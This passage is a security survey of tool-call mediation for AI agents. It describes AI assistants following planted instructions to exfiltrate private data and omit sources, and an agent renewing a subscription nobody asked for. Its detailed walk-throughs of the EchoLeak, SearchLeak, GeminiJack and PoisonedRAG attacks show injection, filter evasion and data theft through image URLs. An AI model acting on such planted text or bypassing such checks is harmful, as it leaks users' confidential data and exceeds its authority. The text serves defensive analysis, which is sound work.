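# Tool-call mediation for AI agents and the risks of browser, email, document, retrieval and API connectors

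## How agents use connectors and where calls can be checked

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result until it has finished the task. A connector is the software and credentials that let an agent read from or act on a service, such as a mailbox, a web browser or a document store. The service can also be an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data or actions from another. A connector usually has the same permissions as the person who set it up. An agent connected to a mailbox can therefore open any message that its user can open and, if the connector allows it, send mail in the user's name.

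Much of what an agent reads through connectors comes from strangers. Anyone can send an email or comment on a public web page, and text planted there can change what the agent does next. Tool-call mediation is one response. A tool call is a structured request by the model to run a named function with given arguments. A mediator is a component outside the model that inspects the proposed call and allows, changes, holds or blocks it.

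### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the unread mail in a work mailbox. Ordinary software, often called the harness, connects the model to its tools. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the general workflow, which in this case runs as follows.

1. The harness assembles the context, meaning all the text that the model will receive. The context starts with a system prompt, in which the developer describes the available tools and sets guidelines. The harness then adds the user's request.
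2. The harness sends the context to the model, and the model returns a tool call. The call might name a function for fetching email, with an argument that limits the search to unread messages.
3. The harness runs the call. The connector presents its credential to the mail service, which returns a record for each message, with an identifier, a sender, a subject and a body.
4. The harness appends these records to the context and sends the whole context to the model again.
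5. The model either proposes another call, for instance to open an attachment, or writes the summary for the user.

*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) expresses the loop as H(t+1) = H(t) · (tool, o), where H(t) is the conversation history at step t, o is the text that a tool returns, and the dot means "with this appended". The formula includes no check on o, so a stranger's email enters the history as soon as the tool returns it, and the model draws on it in later steps.

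The model outputs only text, so an email call doesn't change the mailbox until the harness executes it. The call can be checked before then. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, calls the boundary between a proposed call and its execution the chokepoint, because a mediator there can veto an action even if planted text led the model to propose it.

Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools offered by separate servers. Each server supplies descriptions of its tools, and these descriptions also influence the model. Zhao and colleagues point out that a malicious server operator can therefore plant text in a description that affects the agent before it calls any tool.

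Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means searching a document collection and placing the best matches in the model's context before it answers. An assistant with access to years of company mail might use it to find the few messages relevant to a question. The search, not the user, selects those messages, so an attacker can write one to match likely questions. Researchers did this in the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Willison (2025) describes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

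### Planted text in the context

Conventional computers have structural ways to keep code and data apart. For example, an operating system can mark a region of memory as data, and the processor will refuse to run anything stored there. Language models have no equivalent. According to Shaw, the model receives the user's request and the body of a retrieved email as a single stream of tokens, the small units of text that it processes. The harness labels each message by role, such as "user" or "tool", but the label is only more input and does not prevent the model from following an instruction that came from a tool. Developers can also put markers around retrieved text or tell the model to ignore any instructions inside it. In Shaw's view, these measures make attacks harder but still do not separate instructions from data.

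In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text in content the agent reads to change what the agent does. The attacker cannot edit the system prompt or the user's request, and the tools may all work as intended. This differs from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get forbidden output from the model. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that developers confuse the two and then dismiss injection as irrelevant to them.

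In instruction injection, the model treats planted text as a command. One of the unread messages might contain an instruction to forward confidential mail to an outside address. If the attack works, the model proposes a call to send mail, although the user asked only for a summary. In a similar example from Shaw, a user asks an agent to confirm that every vendor on a checklist exists in a database. The document has a comment, hidden from human readers, that contains an instruction to look up the vendors' bank details and email them out, and the user sees only a completed checklist.

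In data injection, the model mistakes planted text for trusted data. Choi and colleagues classify the contents of a mail record by who controls them. They count the message identifier and the sender's address as trusted because the mail service generates them, and the subject and body as untrusted because whoever wrote the message chose them. Punctuation separates the fields and messages. An attacker can imitate that punctuation inside the body of an email, and the model may then see a second message, apparently from a colleague, when the mail service returned only one.

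Choi and colleagues found that models respond even to inexact imitations, including characters that the tool had already marked as plain text. In older attacks such as SQL injection, which targets database queries, the planted characters must match the exact syntax that a parser accepts.

In a simplified version of their notation, I stands for the instructions, T for trusted data, U for untrusted data and A for the attacker's text. The model actually receives LLM(I, T, U + A), with the attacker's text inside the untrusted data.

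- After a successful instruction injection, the output is close to that of LLM(I + A, T, U), as if the attacker's text had been part of the instructions.
- After a successful data injection, the output is close to that of LLM(I, T + A, U), as if it had been part of the trusted data.

Instruction injection diverts the agent from the user's task, so the resulting call may look out of place to a mediator. Under data injection, the agent continues with the task but uses the attacker's values. If the user has asked it to pay any invoice that the finance director approves by email, a forged approval produces a payment call of the kind the user requested. Defenses that separate commands from data give little protection here, since the planted text need not contain a command.

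### The agent's authority

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler in a system directory called SYSX, and the operating system allowed the compiler to write files there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing data.

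Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It could write files on behalf of the user who ran it or under its own licence to write in SYSX, but it could not specify which authority a particular write relied on. He found the obvious fixes inadequate, because banning debugging output in SYSX would block people with legitimate access to the directory, and a list of sensitive files would need constant revision. Tymshare added a system call that let a program select one of its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's solution is the capability, a token that both identifies a resource and authorizes its use. The compiler would write debugging output only through a capability supplied by the user, and a user without access to the billing file could not supply one for that file.

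A mail agent is in a similar position, since it acts with the user's authority on text that anyone may have written. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article from a software-security company, draws this comparison and recommends capabilities for agents. The comparison is imperfect, because Hardy's compiler used different code for statistics and debugging output, and its programmers therefore knew which authority each write should use. A model, however, could mistake a stranger's sentence for the user's request and use the user's capability to carry it out. Capabilities would still limit the damage, because an agent whose only token permits reading unread mail cannot use it to send anything.

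The same gap between access and permission can appear without an attacker. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and amount may be within the limits, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract. OpenAI's point is that having valid credentials for a system doesn't establish that a particular action there is part of the agent's task.

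Whether a manipulated agent can leak data depends on what else it can reach. Willison lists three conditions that together permit data theft:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally, which gives stolen data a way out.

A mailbox meets the first two conditions by itself because it holds both private correspondence and messages from strangers. A function for sending mail meets the third, but so can a tool that requests a web page, an image that loads from an outside server, or a link for the user to click, since each can carry private data in the web address. Willison warns that MCP makes it easy to combine all three conditions by accident because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. He advises them to avoid the combination because he knows of no fully reliable way to prevent the injection.

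Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns similar conditions into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously and requires human approval or another reliable form of validation. The rule also covers harms other than data theft, such as deleting a file, which changes state without sending data anywhere.

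Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical mail assistant and finds several acceptable designs. The assistant could read only messages from trustworthy senders, or work in a test environment that holds nothing sensitive. It could also read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

Posting as simonw (2025) in a discussion of *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that an agent with untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state can cause harm even without access to private data, so it is wrong to call that combination safe. His objection is much weaker if designers take "sensitive systems" to cover everything worth protecting from change, but few useful agents would then qualify for that combination. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its job requires.

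### Where a check can stand

A check can happen at several points between the stranger's email and its possible consequences, with different information available at each.

The earliest check can take place before the model reads the content. A filter at this point has access to the full text of each message and often its origin. It can remove suspicious passages, redact secrets or exclude mail from unknown senders. It cannot take into account what the model will do with the text, because the model has not yet proposed an action. Zhao and colleagues consider exhaustive inspection of tool results infeasible. The results are often long, and an attacker can build up an unsafe command over several steps so that no single result contains it.

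A check on the proposed tool call has more definite information to examine. For a call to send mail, the mediator receives the recipient, subject and text, and can compare them with the user's original request. Shaw tests three mediators of this type. The first applies fixed rules to the arguments, such as a list of allowed addresses. The second works out what the user wants and exposes only the tools needed for it, so a request for a summary would not make the mail-sending function available. The third is a second language model that reviews each call against the request.

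The mediator also needs rules from a source that the attacker cannot influence. ClawGuard, built by Zhao and colleagues, derives its rules from the user's stated objective and asks the user to confirm them before the agent calls any outside tool, when it has not yet retrieved any planted text. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) takes the permitted destination from the tool's registration and the purpose from the active task. It ignores the model's explanations and any claim of authority inside the call's arguments.

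Checks on tool calls can miss what a call does when it runs. If the agent asks to run a script, the mediator receives the command but may learn nothing about the files the script opens or the servers it contacts. *Kairos* (2026) describes the general limitation that a monitor at this layer has access only to the actions an agent declares.

The service that holds the data or credentials can apply its own check. A mail server can refuse to send mail when the token permits only reading, and a payment system can refuse a transfer above a threshold. The check covers requests from both registered tools and scripts, as long as both must go through the service. OpenAI advises organizations to place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, and to issue short-lived credentials that cover only the task. The service usually knows which account is making a request and what the request is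 for, but it has no record of the conversation, so it can't distinguish a permitted transfer the user requested from one the user didn't.

Checks on network traffic and on the running program can catch actions that the agent did not declare. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system, while a tool is running. It can block one harmful request inside a script and let the rest proceed. *Kairos* confines the agent in an isolation layer and puts its monitor outside that layer, on the host computer, where all of the agent's input and output must pass. These systems cover more actions but have less information about what the actions mean. A network monitor may detect that data is going to a certain server but not show whether the user wanted it to go there. *Kairos* acknowledges that a monitor that can only allow or block actions must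 either refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through, so it holds uncertain effects before releasing them.

The agent's answer also needs to be checked. A summary may contain a link or an image address with private data in it, and the data leaves when the user's software loads the image. No tool call sends the data, so a mediator that inspects only tool calls would miss the transfer. The software that displays the answer can prevent it by blocking images and links to unapproved sites.

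Finally, the system can ask the user to approve the call. The user knows what the task was meant to achieve, which no other check can establish directly. But the user's decision depends on what the approval screen shows. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. *The Claws in Plain Sight* ties each approval to a digital fingerprint of the complete call, so changing any argument later cancels the approval. Neither measure helps when people confirm without reading, a failure that Meta mentions among the limits of its own rule.

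### Requirements for a reference monitor

Computer scientists worked out the requirements for such a check in the 1970s. The United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that some of them might write programs to attack the system. The proposed solution was a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorized uses. A reference monitor must meet three requirements.

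- The system must always invoke it. If some programs can go around the monitor, they become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standard.
- It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter the monitor can make it approve anything.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

The requirement that the system always invoke the monitor corresponds to the principle of complete mediation, under which the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. The principle also calls for a dependable way to identify the source of each request. Agents have the most trouble with this part because the model issues every request to send mail, whether the idea came from the user or from an email.

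Complete mediation also gives designers reason to be sceptical of systems that save time by reusing earlier decisions. *AgentBouncer* uses a language model to judge requests that its preset profile does not cover, and it stores the answers for the rest of the run. The language model can also extend a permission from one resource to everything below a common ancestor, for example from one file to a whole directory. Repeated requests then go through faster, but the system does not check the purpose of each one again. Using a language model as judge also makes the third requirement harder to meet, because nobody can test such a model completely.

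In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply the requirements, which they call Anderson's reference-monitor criteria, to existing agents. They conclude that safety rules in an agent's prompt satisfy none of them. The rules are text in the same context as the attacker's text, and only the model's own behaviour enforces them.

Li and colleagues also compared agents with operating systems, using 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks. They judged that agents had a full equivalent of only 11 and no equivalent of 65, most of which were protections. These verdicts rest largely on documentation, source code and published research, so the team ran experiments on 25 of the mechanisms in three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Sixteen results matched the original analysis, seven made it more precise and two changed the verdict.

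The experiments showed clear failures of the first two requirements. Each tool had its own access checks, so when the file tool blocked a write, the agent could write the file through the command line instead. All three agents also accepted a forged entry in a saved transcript as a genuine user message when they resumed a session. Li and colleagues tested whether attackers could get past the boundaries, not how often they do, so the results don't estimate the risk in ordinary use.

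Some designers have focused on building a monitor that people can verify. *Agenra* (2026) presents a language for writing authorization rules and a small program that enforces them, with mathematical proofs about the program's functions. The design assumes that nobody can modify the monitor or the path calls take to reach it. Even then, the monitor can enforce only the rules it has. A trusted search tool can return text an attacker wrote. If someone has compromised the company's address directory, the monitor can follow its lookup rule correctly and still approve a message to the wrong person.

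## An email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their employer's email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal some of this material by sending an employee an email. The employee did not need to open the message or click on anything. The researchers named the attack EchoLeak. The public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

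### From the inbox to the attacker's server

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation and searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only people inside the organization can query Copilot, but anyone can email them, so Copilot searches messages from strangers along with internal documents. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' own report, explains how Aim's research team exploited this.

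The attack starts with an email that looks like ordinary business mail and contains no malware. It takes effect only when the employee asks Copilot about something else. The team wrote a long message about several routine subjects, such as onboarding and leave, so that Copilot's search would probably select part of it. Ravia reports that this worked for questions on various topics but gives no success rate.

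The model then receives the employee's question, any relevant internal documents and part of the stranger's email in a single context. It follows the instructions planted in the email, picking out the most sensitive information in that context and writing it into a web address on the attacker's server. Its answer includes an image with that address. When the employee's browser displays the answer, it automatically requests the image. This sends the private data to the server, where the attacker can read it in the log.

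The employee would have little reason to suspect anything. The result would look like a broken link or image, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study by two George Washington University researchers who had no part in the discovery. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it as a source, so the answer did not indicate where the planted text came from.

A "zero-click" attack needs no action on the attacker's message, but it may still depend on something else the employee does. In Ravia's account, the employee has to ask Copilot a question, although any question that retrieves the email will do. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, an article for Fortune, instead describes Copilot as scanning mail in the background, which suggests that the theft could happen at any time.

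Accounts also differ on how much the attacker could reach. Reddy and Gujral write that the email could coerce Copilot into opening internal files. Ravia claims that the attack could leak anything in the model's context, including the conversation so far, the material Copilot had retrieved, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organization. In this narrower account, the loss depends largely on what the employee was asking about, so a question about a planned acquisition would expose far more than one about the holiday calendar.

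### Report, fix and disclosure

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral say Microsoft completed the fix in May. Aim published its findings and Microsoft released its advisory on June 11, 2025. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had no update to install.

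Gruss thought five months was very long for a fix like this. He attributed part of the delay to the problem being new, because Microsoft needed time to involve the right teams and explain it to them.

Nobody has reported a real attack that used EchoLeak. Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists exploitation as "No". A June 14, 2025 assessment by the United States cybersecurity agency CISA, included in the official vulnerability record (GCVE, 2025), also lists it as "none". However, Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organizations at risk until shortly before the disclosure.

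Microsoft gave the flaw the 9.3 score, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both scores are for an attack that needs no account and no help from the user, and both rate the loss of confidentiality at the highest level. Microsoft's score is higher because it also counts effects beyond the vulnerable component and a small risk that the attacker could alter data. Neither score measures how often an attempt would succeed.

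### Why the safeguards failed

Microsoft had placed several defenses along this path. The first was a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, meant to catch planted instructions before they reached Copilot. Microsoft calls such instructions cross-prompt injection attacks, or XPIA. Aim's team avoided detection by addressing the email's instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI.

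Ravia blames a shortage of training data. Injections can be written on almost any subject and in almost any tone or language, and good collections of real examples are scarce. More examples would help only to a point, because business mail is full of requests to find a document or send figures. The same sentence can be a reasonable request to a colleague and an attack on an assistant that reads the colleague's mail. A classifier strict enough to catch every such sentence would also block a lot of legitimate mail.

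The next defense removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answer before the employee could click on them. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting that has more than one way to write a link. The filter recognized the usual form but missed a less common one, and it missed images written that way too. A more dependable filter would check every link and image after the display software had interpreted the answer, however the model had written them.

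At this stage, the team's attack required one click on a link. To remove the click, they needed the browser to load an image from the attacker's server. Browsers enforce a website's content security policy, which lists the servers from which its pages may load images and other material. The attacker's server was not on Copilot's list, so the browser blocked the request.

However, the list permitted about thirty hosts or groups of hosts, including every address under the main SharePoint and Teams domains. Aim's team searched these services for one that would contact other servers on request. They found a suitable function in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A function in Teams had no such condition. The browser sent its image request to Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams forwarded it to the attacker's server with the private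 data included.

In his commentary on the attack, Willison calls the Teams function an open redirect, meaning an address that sends the browser on to any other address. Ravia instead describes a server that makes the onward request itself, and says a redirect would not have worked for an image. The content security policy governs only what the browser contacts, and the browser contacted only Teams. Teams had become a confused deputy, because an attacker could exploit its place on the policy's list of allowed sites.

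Copilot's source citations might have alerted the employee afterwards, but they depended on the model including them, and the planted text told it to leave the email out. Ordinary software could instead record the retrieved items and display that record with every answer. Reddy and Gujral recommend a notice in the interface whenever an answer draws on an external source.

Ravia introduces the term "LLM scope violation" for what happened inside the large language model (LLM). In such a violation, instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia argues that precise names help engineers build precise defenses, as the term "stack overflow" did for one class of memory errors. Willison doubts that the pattern is new or needs a name, because every prompt injection exploits the same lack of separation between trusted and untrusted text. Aim sells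 guardrails against scope violations, so it has a commercial interest in the category. Still, software might be able to check whether text from outside the organization is directing the use of data from inside it, as the definition suggests.

### What a tool-call mediator could have seen

The employee's browser, not a Copilot tool call, sent the data out. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send email on its own. A mediator checking Copilot's tool calls would have found a legitimate search related to the employee's question, followed by an answer, with no outbound call to block.

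Refusing the search would have prevented the leak, but it would not have been justified, because the employee had asked a proper question and had permission to read the results. Comparing the tool call with the employee's request would not have revealed a problem either, because the two matched.

This gap affects more than one product. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) lists images, clickable links and tool calls as separate ways for data to leave. Willison calls the image version "Markdown exfiltration", and he wrote at the time of EchoLeak that he had already seen attacks of this general kind in a dozen products. His running list of exfiltration cases, *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, continues into 2026.

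Complete mediation therefore has to include displaying the answer. An image address written by the model determines which server receives a request, much as the recipient field of an email determines who receives a message. But most chat software treats the answer as text for a person to read and sends the request without anyone's approval.

### Controls on the answer and its sources

The most direct control is to stop loading images automatically. The client can display a placeholder or omit images, except those the application supplies. This would have stopped EchoLeak's zero-click version at the last step, regardless of what the classifier and link filter had missed.

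It would not have stopped the earlier version with a clickable link. For links, the client can remove every outside address or show the full destination before opening it. Removal is safer, because few people could tell whether a long web address contains an encoded company secret. Automatic scanners can search an answer for passwords or personal details, but they have a similar problem, since Microsoft notes that an attacker can have the data encoded before it goes into the address.

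Products that need to show images from elsewhere can use a strict list of permitted hosts. EchoLeak shows that ownership is a poor test for deciding which hosts to include. Microsoft owned the Teams service, and the service worked as built, but it would contact any server a caller named. Each permitted host needs a review of what it does with the addresses it receives. Wildcards make this review much harder because a single entry can cover many services run by different teams, and one of them may add a fetching function later.

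Reddy and Gujral suggest routing images through a signed media proxy, which fetches an image for the browser only if the address carries a valid, unexpired signature. The application signs the addresses of images it has chosen to display, and the model cannot sign an address that an attacker supplied. Without the signature check, the proxy would fetch any address and have the same weakness as the Teams function.

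Other controls act earlier, when Copilot selects its sources. If the system keeps mail from outside senders separate from internal files, the planted text never enters the same context as the private data. Reddy and Gujral propose that an assistant answer from internal sources by default and use external material only when the user asks for it. They add that Microsoft's patches reportedly introduced options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications.

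Leaving the email out of the context at retrieval is a deterministic defense, because the model cannot act on text it never receives. Microsoft's Spotlighting technique instead labels untrusted text inside the context, by putting random delimiters at each end, inserting a special character throughout, or converting the whole text into a standard encoding. Microsoft classifies this as a probabilistic defense, which makes an attack less likely without ruling it out.

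This separation makes the assistant less useful. An employee who wants to know whether a customer's emailed request fits the signed contract needs the assistant to use both documents in one answer, and allowing that exception makes a leak possible again for that question. Separation also relies on correct labels for where text came from. If a colleague forwards a stranger's message or pastes part of it into a shared document, the system may treat the text as internal.

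Permissions can reduce the loss when these measures fail. Microsoft advises customers to apply sensitivity labels to files and set policies that prevent Copilot from summarising them. Ravia states that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator's settings could have prevented EchoLeak. Both can be true, because a label could have kept a particular file out of the answer while the attack still took whatever else was there.

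There is little evidence on how well the controls would work. Reddy and Gujral rate eight defenses against six steps of the attack, but the ratings are theoretical, since they neither reproduced EchoLeak nor ran any experiments. Some ratings are also hard to reconcile with their text. They rate separation by source in their table as failing against the zero-click leak, yet they write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. The claim in the text is more convincing, because the planted instructions would then not reach the model.

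### SearchLeak

A year later, the security company Varonis disclosed a different flaw in Copilot, which it named SearchLeak. It is easy to confuse with EchoLeak because both attacks send data out through an image in Copilot's answer, and Microsoft gave both advisories the same title. SearchLeak has its own catalogue number, CVE-2026-42824, and unlike EchoLeak, it requires the victim to click a link.

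Varonis's *SearchLeak* (2026) describes the attack on Copilot's enterprise search page. The link leads to a genuine Microsoft address, so anti-phishing tools would be unlikely to block it. The address contains a search query, which Copilot treated as instructions and carried out as soon as the page opened. In Varonis's example, the instructions told Copilot to find an email and put its subject line into the address of an image.

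Copilot had a safeguard against dangerous formatting in its answers. It wrapped the finished text in a marker that made the browser show the formatting as plain characters. But the page displayed the answer while the model was still writing it. The browser therefore requested the image before Copilot wrapped the text, and that request leaked the data.

The content security policy again permitted the request. This time the relay was Bing, whose image search fetches a picture from any address a visitor supplies. Ravia had already listed Bing among the permitted hosts in 2025. A review of every host on that list after EchoLeak might have found this route before Varonis did.

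In Varonis's example, the attack took the subject line of one message, which happened to include a security code. Varonis says the flaw could also expose calendars, meeting notes and company files, and could lead to account takeover. This is plausible because Copilot can search whatever the employee can open, but the published walk-through covers only the subject line.

Microsoft published its advisory for SearchLeak, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on June 4, eleven days before Varonis published its report. It says that Microsoft had fully mitigated the flaw, and it records no exploitation. Microsoft rates the flaw "Critical" on its own severity scale but gives it a numerical score of only 6.5, partly because the victim has to click. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails*, the National Vulnerability Database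 scored it 7.5 by assuming that no user action was necessary, which contradicts Varonis's description.

The two attacks ended in nearly the same way but began differently, so the controls that would have helped also differ. The entries below are based on the published accounts of each attack, not on tests.

| Control | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for planted text in mail | Missed the email | Looks in the wrong place, since the instructions came through the search page |
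| Keeping outside mail apart from internal files | Would have stopped it | No effect, because the attack needed only the victim's own data |
| Cleaning up the answer | Missed an uncommon notation | Happened too late |
| No automatic image loading | Would have stopped the zero-click version | Would have stopped the published attack |
| Permitted hosts that never relay requests | Would have stopped the zero-click version | Would have stopped the published attack |
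| Mediator for tool calls only | No outbound call to refuse | No outbound call to refuse |

Varonis recommends cleaning the answer as it is displayed, instead of after the model finishes. For a streamed answer, this means checking each link or image before the browser receives it. The software may have to hold back a few words until it can determine whether they are part of an address, which adds a short delay.

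Mediators that check an action against the user's request would also have difficulty detecting SearchLeak. In EchoLeak, the employee's question was genuine and the planted text came from a retrieved email, so the system could in principle have told them apart by source. In SearchLeak, the attacker's text arrived as the user's own query, so a mediator that compared the mailbox search with the apparent request would have found that they matched. The search page could have avoided this by filling in the query and waiting for the employee to submit it, which would at least have given the employee a chance to read it.

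## Poisoned documents in enterprise search and retrieval

EchoLeak depended on Copilot's search selecting part of a stranger's email. Workplace search tools also cover shared documents, calendars and internal websites, and an attacker who can add text to any of these may be able to change the answers employees receive. Researchers call this knowledge poisoning. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that the attacker needs no access to the model's weights. The planted text can also persist across queries and sessions, according to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). One document can therefore affect many employees before somebody finds and removes it.

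### How a search ranks passages

A typical system prepares its collection in advance and then searches it for each question.

1. Software splits each document into passages, for example of about a hundred words each.
2. An encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers, processes each passage. The resulting list is the passage's embedding, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings.
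3. When an employee asks a question, the system computes an embedding for the question too.
4. The system scores the passages by how close their embeddings are to the question's.
5. It places the k highest-scoring passages in the model's context, and the model uses them to write an answer.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) defines the score of a passage T for a question Q as S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)), where the encoders f_Q and f_T turn the question and the passage into lists of numbers. Sim can be the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The score does not measure whether a passage is true or who wrote it.

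A planted passage must therefore score high enough to be among the k passages retrieved (the retrieval condition) and lead the model to give the attacker's answer (the generation condition). These conditions can conflict, because a passage that merely repeated the question would rank near the top but contain no answer for the model to give. To satisfy both, Zou and colleagues build each passage from two parts, one for each condition.

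Suppose an employee asks for the hotel spending limit in Berlin, and the system retrieves five passages (k = 5). An attacker has planted passages that give a false limit. The scores in this example are invented.

| Rank | No attack | Three planted passages | Five planted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Travel policy, 0.81 | Planted, 0.88 | Planted, 0.88 |
| 2 | Berlin office guide, 0.74 | Planted, 0.86 | Planted, 0.86 |
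| 3 | Expenses FAQ, 0.70 | Planted, 0.84 | Planted, 0.84 |
| 4 | Last year's policy, 0.66 | Travel policy, 0.81 | Planted, 0.83 |
| 5 | Trip report, 0.61 | Berlin office guide, 0.74 | Planted, 0.82 |

A single planted passage would only need to score above 0.61 to enter the context. Three would outnumber the passages from the genuine policy, and five would remove them entirely, leaving the model with no evidence that the limit is wrong. The size of the collection offers little protection, because a million more passages about other subjects would score below these and not affect what is retrieved.

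### GeminiJack

Gemini Enterprise, Google's set of AI assistant tools for companies, can search an organization's email, calendars and documents. In December 2025, Noma Security published GeminiJack, an attack on Gemini Enterprise. The attack had also worked on Vertex AI Search, Google's platform for building search tools.

*GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* (Paganini, 2025) quotes Noma's description of the attack. The attacker writes an ordinary-looking document, calendar event or email that contains instructions, and shares it with someone at the company. An employee later searches for something routine, such as fourth-quarter budget plans. The search retrieves the attacker's document, and Gemini follows its instructions to search the connected sources for terms such as "acquisition" and put the results into the address of an image, which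 sends them out, as in EchoLeak.

The employee does not have to open the document. Companies choose in advance which sources the assistant can search. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* quotes Noma's researchers as saying that this access then applies to all user queries. An outsider who shared a file could therefore add text to a collection that the assistant already searched.

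Accounts differ on whose search could retrieve the file. In SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, the attacker shares it with the victim, who then runs the search. In TechFinitive's *GeminiJack zero-click vulnerability exposes dangerous underbelly of the AI revolution*, any employee who searches for budgets can trigger the attack. If the search respected the file's sharing settings, the attack could affect only people with access to it; otherwise, sharing the file with one person would have exposed the whole company.

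Infosecurity Magazine and SC Media say Noma reported the flaw in June 2025. TechNadu's *New AI-Native Threat* gives May 6, possibly a month-first reading of 05/06/25. Google confirmed receipt in August, and SC Media reports that Google and Noma had resolved the issue by November.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search interact with their retrieval and indexing systems. It also separated the two products, and Vertex AI Search no longer uses the same language-model workflows. Noma says the fix addresses the confusion between instructions and content during retrieval. But Sasi Levi, who leads Noma's security research, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details and that Noma did not know which specific changes Google had made. This makes it hard to judge whether a differently written document could still succeed.

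The amount of data an attacker could steal is also uncertain. Paganini writes that an attacker could take years of email and entire document repositories with a single injection. But according to Levi's account in TechNadu, the team extracted lengthy emails and did not verify how much data the image address could carry. Noma sells software for securing AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in how serious such flaws appear.

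A mediator would have had more to inspect in GeminiJack than in EchoLeak, because GeminiJack's planted instructions made the assistant search for additional material. If Gemini issued those searches as separate tool calls, a mediator could have compared each one with the employee's question. It might have blocked a search about acquisitions when the employee had asked about a budget. But if the planted instructions had called for more budget documents, the resulting search would have been much harder to distinguish from one made to answer the employee's question.

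### Success rates in PoisonedRAG

Noma showed that its attack could work but gave no success rate. Zou and colleagues had already measured how often planted passages change an answer, using three public collections of texts. They selected 100 factual questions from each, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to every question, and added five passages supporting each wrong answer. The system retrieved five passages per question. In this version of the attack, the attacker could not read the collection, inspect or query the retriever, or query the model that wrote the answers.

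When Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers, the attack succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions (2.7 million texts), 99% from HotpotQA (5.2 million) and 91% from MS-MARCO (8.8 million). Rates across all eight models ranged from 88% to 99%. Software counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared in the output. The team also checked the Natural Questions outputs by hand and found broadly similar rates, although GPT-4's fell from 97% to 92%.

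Other tests examined the two conditions separately. Passages that only repeated the question filled the context but produced the attacker's answer at most 6% of the time. Passages that only stated the falsehood succeeded on 69% of questions from Natural Questions, 57% from MS-MARCO and 100% from HotpotQA. These success rates varied largely with how often the search found the passages, and on HotpotQA it found nearly all of them. An attacker may therefore need only a false document on the right subject.

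The main experiment favoured the attacker. On Natural Questions, 96% of the retrieved passages were planted, so the model had almost no genuine evidence against the false answer. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, objects that such tests measure whether a model follows the attacker's text but not whether it can weigh conflicting sources.

### Tests with one planted passage

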